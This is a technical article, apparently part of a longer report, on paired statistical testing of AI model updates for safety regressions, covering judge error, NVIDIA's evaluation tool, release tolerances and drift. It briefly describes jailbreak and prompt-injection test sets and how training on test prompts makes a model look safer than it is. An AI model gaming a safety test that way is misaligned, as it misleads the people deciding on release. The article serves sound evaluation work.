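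A second judge can remove many random errors. If two judges each flag 2% of safe responses independently, and a response fails only when both flag it, the false-flag rate drops to 0.04% and the 19 false flips in each direction almost vanish. However, this rule also misses more real failures, since either judge can let one through. Real judges also share biases. The two judges in *Beyond the Document* agreed on at least 95% of labels, but both were Claude models, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

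Both judges must also apply the same criterion. *Technical Report 148* found that general language models and specialised safety classifiers disagreed systematically on adversarial prompts. The general models checked whether the response refused the request, while the classifiers checked whether the whole exchange contained harmful material. When a model cleanly refuses a dangerous request, a general model therefore records a pass and a classifier may record a failure, though both are correct by their own standards.

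Blind review of the flips deals with false flags from either cause. In the example with 29 regressions and 19 fixes, accurate reviewers would read 48 pairs of responses and keep about 10, all of them regressions. In the example with 39 and 19, they would read 58 pairs and keep none. The reviewers should not know which version wrote a response or how the judge labelled it, because someone looking for regressions may judge the new version more harshly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) is a good model. Two annotators independently labelled every response without seeing the model's identity or the judge's label, and settled all 332 disagreements before comparing their labels with the judge's. Kadadekar's review of 63 flips had only one reader, so it is unknown how many of the 17 a second reader would have confirmed.

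Reviewing only the flips won't catch harmful answers on prompts where the judge passed both versions. If both answers were harmful, b and c stay correct, but both measured failure rates are too low. If only the new version's answer was harmful, the review misses a real regression.

Regressions that the judge misses can bias the result even if reviewers check every recorded flip correctly. Suppose an update causes 20 regressions and 20 fixes, and the judge misses half of the new version's harmful answers but none of the old version's. The judge records 10 regressions and 20 fixes. Reviewers would confirm all 30 flips as real, and the update would look like an improvement.

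The tester therefore also needs a random sample of the prompts that did not flip, including those on which both versions seemed safe. The sample has to be fairly large. In the example with 29 and 19, about 950 prompts seem safe on both versions. If reviewers check 100 of them and find no missed failures, up to 3% of the 950, or about 28 prompts, could still be missed failures at 95% confidence. That is more than the regression the test was meant to find. Checking 300 and finding none lowers the limit to 1%, or about 9 prompts.

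Human labels on a random sample can also be used to correct the test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts a test's threshold for the judge's rates of false flags and correct detections. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's average over all items by the average gap between judge and human on the labelled ones. In its simulations, several kinds of judge bias raised the false alarm rate of ordinary tests, but the rate for the corrected tests stayed close to 5%.

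For a paired comparison, the labelled sample must include responses from both versions. A correction based only on the old version's responses would apply a false-flag rate of 2% to both and leave the false regression of 39 to 19 in place. The correction is also imprecise with a small sample. If people label both responses to 200 random prompts, its standard error in that example is 1.7 points, almost as large as the 2-point bias it is meant to remove. Reading the 58 flips takes less than a third as much work and removes every false flag among them. A developer with limited human reading time should have people read all the flips first, then as large a random sample of the remaining prompts as possible.

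## NVIDIA's comparison tool: from a p-value to a release decision

After people have checked the flips, the developer still has to decide whether to release the new version. NVIDIA's testing tool, NeMo Evaluator, bases its verdict on a paired test and a limit on the size of the loss. *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, a page of the tool's documentation, describes the test as the same method that Kübler and colleagues used at Amazon.

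### Four verdicts

The tool matches each problem's result from the old version with the result from the new one, counts regressions and fixes, and runs the exact test to see whether regressions are in excess. It then compares the net change with a tolerance, which is 5 percentage points unless the user changes it, and returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | NVIDIA's advice |
|---|---|---|
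| Pass | no evidence of a meaningful regression | proceed |
| Warn | significant, but within the tolerance | read the flipped problems |
| Block | significant and beyond the tolerance | fix the new version or reject it |
| Inconclusive | too little data to detect a loss as large as the tolerance | test more problems |

After a middle verdict, a person decides whether to release the model, much as with SURE's "escalate". In an automated pipeline, the tool's strict mode returns one exit code for a block and another for a warning or an inconclusive result, so the developer can choose whether a warning stops the release.

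NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about repeated runs. In *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, the tool pairs each run of a problem with the same-numbered run on the other version. *RefusalBench* paired runs this way and got a statistic of 109, when the prompts supported about 23. In *Evaluation Result Format*, the tool averages each problem's runs before comparing the versions, which avoids counting one change several times.

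When scores are averaged over several runs, the cut-off for a correct answer also matters. By default, the tool counts any score above zero as correct, so a prompt that the new version handles safely on one run in five averages 0.2 and passes. A cut-off of 0.5, which NVIDIA suggests for scores from a judge, amounts to a majority vote. A safety tester who wants any harmful run to count as a failure would need a cut-off just below 1.

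### Twelve regressions, two fixes and a 5-point tolerance

The invented table A, with 12 regressions and 2 fixes on 500 prompts, shows a statistically significant regression (one-sided exact p = 0.006). The net change is 2 percentage points, well within the default tolerance, so the tool would warn but not block the release. NVIDIA suggests a tolerance of 1 point for sensitive comparisons such as compression, and at that setting the tool would block the release on the same counts.

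Such a limit makes sense for accuracy because, with enough questions, a test can detect a loss too small for any user to notice, and a 0.1-point loss is a poor reason to reject a much faster model. The Amazon team's 8-bit cache lowered the 8B Llama model's accuracy by 0.79 points, with a p-value of about one in 60,000, but would trigger only a warning even at a 1-point tolerance.

A tolerance of 5 points is far too loose for safety prompts. The old version in table A fails 4% of harmful prompts, so a new version could fail 9%, more than twice as many, and still be within the tolerance. So would the rise in harmful responses in Anthropic's tests, from 2.9% for Claude Mythos 5 to 5.3% for its successor.

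Adding easy prompts can also change the verdict, because it shrinks the net change without affecting the p-value. If table A had 700 more prompts that both versions passed, the net change would fall to 0.83 points, and a 1-point tolerance would produce a warning instead of a block. A developer should therefore choose the prompt set and the tolerance together, before the run.

NVIDIA has a second tool for decisions that cover several benchmarks. *Implementing Quality Gates* sets a separate limit for each benchmark, such as 1 point for critical ones and 1.5 points for supporting ones, and blocks certification of a release if a required benchmark is missing. This last rule would suit safety testing well because it stops a developer from quietly leaving out the group of prompts on which the new version did badly.

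The gate passes or fails an update by comparing the measured change with the limit. It also calculates a 95% confidence interval, but the interval doesn't determine the result. The only stated minimum sample size is 10 pairs. Suppose a safety set has 500 prompts, 4% of them flip and the limit is 1 point. An update that made no difference would breach the limit about 11% of the time, and one that truly raised the failure rate by 1.5 points would pass about a third of the time. The non-inferiority test used for SafeStart is stricter because it requires the whole confidence interval to lie within the margin.

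The gate also offers a relative limit, meant for benchmarks with low scores, where a loss of 1 point is a large share of the score. Safety scores are usually high, so this limit would not help if the tester scores passes. A fall from 96% safe to 94% safe is a relative loss of only 2.1%, although harmful answers have risen by half. The tester would have to score failures instead and tell the tool that lower is better. None of NVIDIA's example policies combines that setting with a relative limit, so the tester would first need to check that the two work together.

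### A mislabelled table of detectable effects

To help users choose a sample size, NVIDIA lists the smallest effect that a test can detect with 80% power for different numbers of discordant pairs. The numbers fit a different description. They match the formula

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × √(0.1/N)

where N is the number of all paired prompts, flipped or not, and 0.1 is an assumed flip rate of 10%. This is the sample-size formula from the Amazon comparison, solved for the net change. The multiplier 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. Kübler and colleagues give 10% as a typical flip rate for compressed models.

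| Number in NVIDIA's table | Effect NVIDIA lists | Formula, if the number is all prompts | Formula, if it is flips (10% of prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 28.0 points | 8.9 points |
| 50 | 12.5% | 12.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 8.8% | 8.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 500 | 3.9% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |

NVIDIA's worked example has the same fault. It considers HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, and supposes that two models agree on 90% of them. That leaves about 16 flips, from which NVIDIA concludes that the test can reliably detect a regression of about 22%. Putting 16 into the formula does give 22%, but N should be 164:

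2.8 × √(0.1/164) = 0.069, or about 7 points

The 22% figure cannot be a net change, because on 164 problems it would require 36 more regressions than fixes, and only 16 problems flip. The tool appears to run a one-sided test, which can detect a net change slightly smaller than 7 points. With 16 flips, the exact one-sided test needs at least 12 regressions to reach significance. It has 80% power when four in five flips are regressions, a net change of about 6 points.

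The error makes a test look about three times weaker than it is. It could also change a verdict if the software uses the number of flips as N. Table B has 30 regressions and 20 fixes on 500 prompts, a difference that isn't significant. With N = 500, the smallest detectable change is 4.0 points, below the default tolerance, so the verdict would be a pass. With N = 50, the smallest detectable change would be 12.5 points, and the verdict would be inconclusive.

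### A pass, and a failure that needs no test

For Table B, Tango's 90% interval for the net change runs from slightly below zero to 4.4 points, so the new version may be as safe as the old one or may fail twice as often. A developer who accepts a 5-point rise in the failure rate can release the new version on that evidence. If the developer accepts only a 1-point rise, the tool would correctly call the result inconclusive.

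A report of a non-significant result should therefore state what the result rules out. The small Python package *paired-eval* includes this in its output. It distinguishes a "bounded null", reported with the size of effect that the data exclude, from results that are uninformative or had no power.

Some failures justify blocking a release without a significance test. If a new version gives working instructions for a dangerous weapon, the developer already knows that it can do so, whatever the p-value. An attacker can also keep trying, so a failure rate of 0.2%, or one prompt in 500, gives an 18% chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts. For this reason, OpenAI scores its multi-turn jailbreak tests by the worst case, counting a model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all of a set number of attacks.

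For the most dangerous requests, the rule should apply to b alone. A limit of zero on the net change would not enforce the rule, because one new severe failure and one fix cancel out, even if the fixed failure was only a mildly rude joke.

The developer should first read the response to confirm that the failure is real, then rerun the prompt several times on both versions. If the old version fails just as often, the update did not cause the problem, and holding it back would leave users with a model that has the same fault. Both versions would then need a fix.

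### Small losses over several releases

A tolerance limits the loss from a single update, but losses within the limit can add up if each version is compared only with its predecessor. One of NVIDIA's example policies checks every change to a model's code or prompts and allows a loss of up to 2 points. If the baseline is always the previous version, ten changes could lead to a total loss of almost 20 points.

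The statistical test has the same weakness. Suppose a reference version fails 20 of 500 harmful prompts. Each later release breaks 12 prompts that its predecessor passed and fixes 8 that it failed, at random. Every comparison with the predecessor is then 12 to 8, with a one-sided exact p-value of 0.25. The expected counts against the reference version, rounded to whole prompts, look quite different:

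| Release | Failures | b and c against the reference | Net change (points) | One-sided exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 12, 8 | +0.8 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 28 | 20, 12 | +1.6 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 32 | 26, 14 | +2.4 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 36 | 31, 15 | +3.2 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 40 | 36, 16 | +4.0 | 0.004 |

By the fifth release, the failure rate has doubled from 4% to 8%, but every release has passed the comparison with its predecessor. The comparison with the reference becomes significant at the third release. A careful developer would correct for making five such comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold for each to 0.01 and delays detection to the fifth release.

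Adding up the five predecessor comparisons would also show the decline, but less clearly, with 60 regressions, 40 fixes and a p-value of 0.028. Prompts that break in one release and recover in a later one count twice in these totals. They don't count in a direct comparison with the reference, which has 52 flips instead of 100 for the same net change.

NVIDIA's example policy for compressed models uses the original 16-bit model as the baseline for every copy, rather than an earlier copy, so losses can't accumulate unnoticed. A developer retraining a model repeatedly has to choose a reference version and keep it available, or at least keep its responses so that the current judge can relabel them.

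However, a fixed reference can hide a recent regression. If one release fixes 15 failures and the next causes 12 new ones, the second release still has three fewer failures than the reference. The developer therefore needs to compare each release with the previous one, to see what the latest update did, and with the fixed reference, to limit the total loss. It also makes sense to move the reference forward after a real improvement, so that losing the improvement later counts as a regression. The reference should stay where it is after a decline, because moving it would hold later releases to a lower standard.

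Some updates never go through either comparison because nobody treats them as releases. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* found that providers' public documentation doesn't consistently explain which changes in behaviour trigger a new safety evaluation.

### False alarms and worn-out prompt sets

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. A developer who makes 12 harmless updates in a year and tests each at the 5% threshold has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. If the developer tests each update separately on ten groups of prompts, that makes 120 tests, and the developer can expect about six false alarms.

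A limit applied without a test can be worse. NVIDIA's policy for checking every change includes HumanEval, with the 2-point limit. If 10% of its 164 problems flip, as in NVIDIA's example, a change with no real effect on accuracy will breach the limit about 19% of the time. With false alarms that frequent, people will soon learn to ignore them. Small changes may flip fewer problems, which would lower the rate.

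Retesting after an alarm is reasonable, but the developer should fix the rule for it in advance. Suppose a developer retests on a fresh set of prompts after each alarm and releases the update if it passes any of three tests. A regression that each test would catch 80% of the time then gets through 49% of the time. A safer rule is to pool the flips from all the planned tests and make one decision.

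A related problem is that a candidate chosen for having the fewest failures tends to look safer than it is. Suppose a developer runs 20 equally safe candidates on the same 500 prompts, and for any two candidates, 4% of prompts pass with one and fail with the other. On average, luck alone will make the chosen candidate look about 1.2 percentage points safer than it is. Testing it on those prompts will favour it, so the final comparison needs prompts that weren't used to choose it.

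Training on the test prompts does more damage. Suppose the developers of the new version in table A had trained it on half of the 500 prompts until it refused them all. The 6 regressions expected in that half would disappear, and all 10 of the old version's failures there would become fixes. The other half would be unchanged, so the expected totals would be 6 regressions and 11 fixes. The frozen set would show an improvement, but users making similar requests that weren't in the training data would still see a failure rate 2 points higher than before.

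OpenAI guards against this in its fixed jailbreak set by taking half the prompts in each evaluation from an attacker model that produced none of the training data. If a new version improved only on the other half, it would probably have learned the familiar attacks without becoming harder to jailbreak in general. Checking for this requires separate values of b and c for each half.

Old prompts can also become too easy. OpenAI has retired two sets of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, because recent models resist nearly all of them. Such a set can no longer show an improvement, but it can still reveal a regression, because the new version could fail prompts that the old one passed. It is therefore worth keeping as a quick check alongside a harder set. OpenAI similarly retests its models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

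The other half of the remedy is to add new test items. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws and compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on it. That test measured capability, but the same method works for safety prompts if the old version is also run on the new items. Twenty items would be enough to detect only a very large regression.

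### What developers publish

The largest developers all compare new models with their predecessors on safety prompts. Their 2026 reports give the results as rates, differences between rates, or verbal summaries. The comparisons described here do not include the counts of regressions and fixes.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists safe-completion rates for the new model and for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the fixed jailbreak tests, each rate has its own 95% confidence interval. Separate intervals can hide a regression that a paired test would detect. For table A, the intervals would be 2.6% to 6.1% for the old version and 4.2% to 8.4% for the new one. They overlap considerably, even though the paired p-value is 0.006. The card describes a regression on hateful image-and-text requests as not significant but omits the test's name and the two counts.

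OpenAI's adaptive tests are harder to pair. The attacker adapts its next message to each answer, so the two versions don't receive the same prompts. A tester could still pair the outcomes by the attacker's goal, recording whether the attacker eventually succeeded against each version.

In its cards, Anthropic gives rates for each model and describes some comparisons in words. It describes Claude Opus 5's behaviour in longer conversations as in line with that of Opus 4.8, and reports fewer failed and borderline responses on a new set of election conversations. Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 5's overall performance "comparable" to Sonnet 4.6's, and had also updated its conversations about tracking and surveillance. "Comparable" could mean that both versions failed the same few prompts, or that Sonnet 5 passed many prompts that Sonnet 4.6 had failed but failed about as many others.

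Separate rates are sometimes enough to show that a difference is significant. The harmful-response rates of Claude Mythos 5 and its successor add up to 8.24%, so their flip rate can be no higher than that. At that flip rate, the difference of 2.42 points would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test with about 540 independent prompts, and with fewer if the models shared some failures. With that many prompts, the separate rates would not settle whether a smaller difference was significant.

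Google publishes the difference directly. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, lists a +0.10% change in text safety from Gemini 3.0 Pro, labeled "non-egregious". This appears to mean slightly more violations, since the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* lists −3.1% for a model it describes as safer than its predecessor. Another card, from Google DeepMind, also reports a −0.08% change in unjustified refusals.

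These figures are net changes. If 2% of prompts flipped, a rise of 0.10 points would need about 54,000 prompts to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% threshold. Without the flip rate and the number of prompts, a reader can't tell whether the change is noise. The label "non-egregious" adds information about severity, which none of the counts measure.

Developers can also respond to a regression by adjusting the model instead of simply releasing or blocking it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the company adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it observed regressions in jailbreak resistance. An adjusted model is effectively a new version, so it needs another run on both the harmful and the benign prompts. The developer could publish b and c for each set, four numbers in total.
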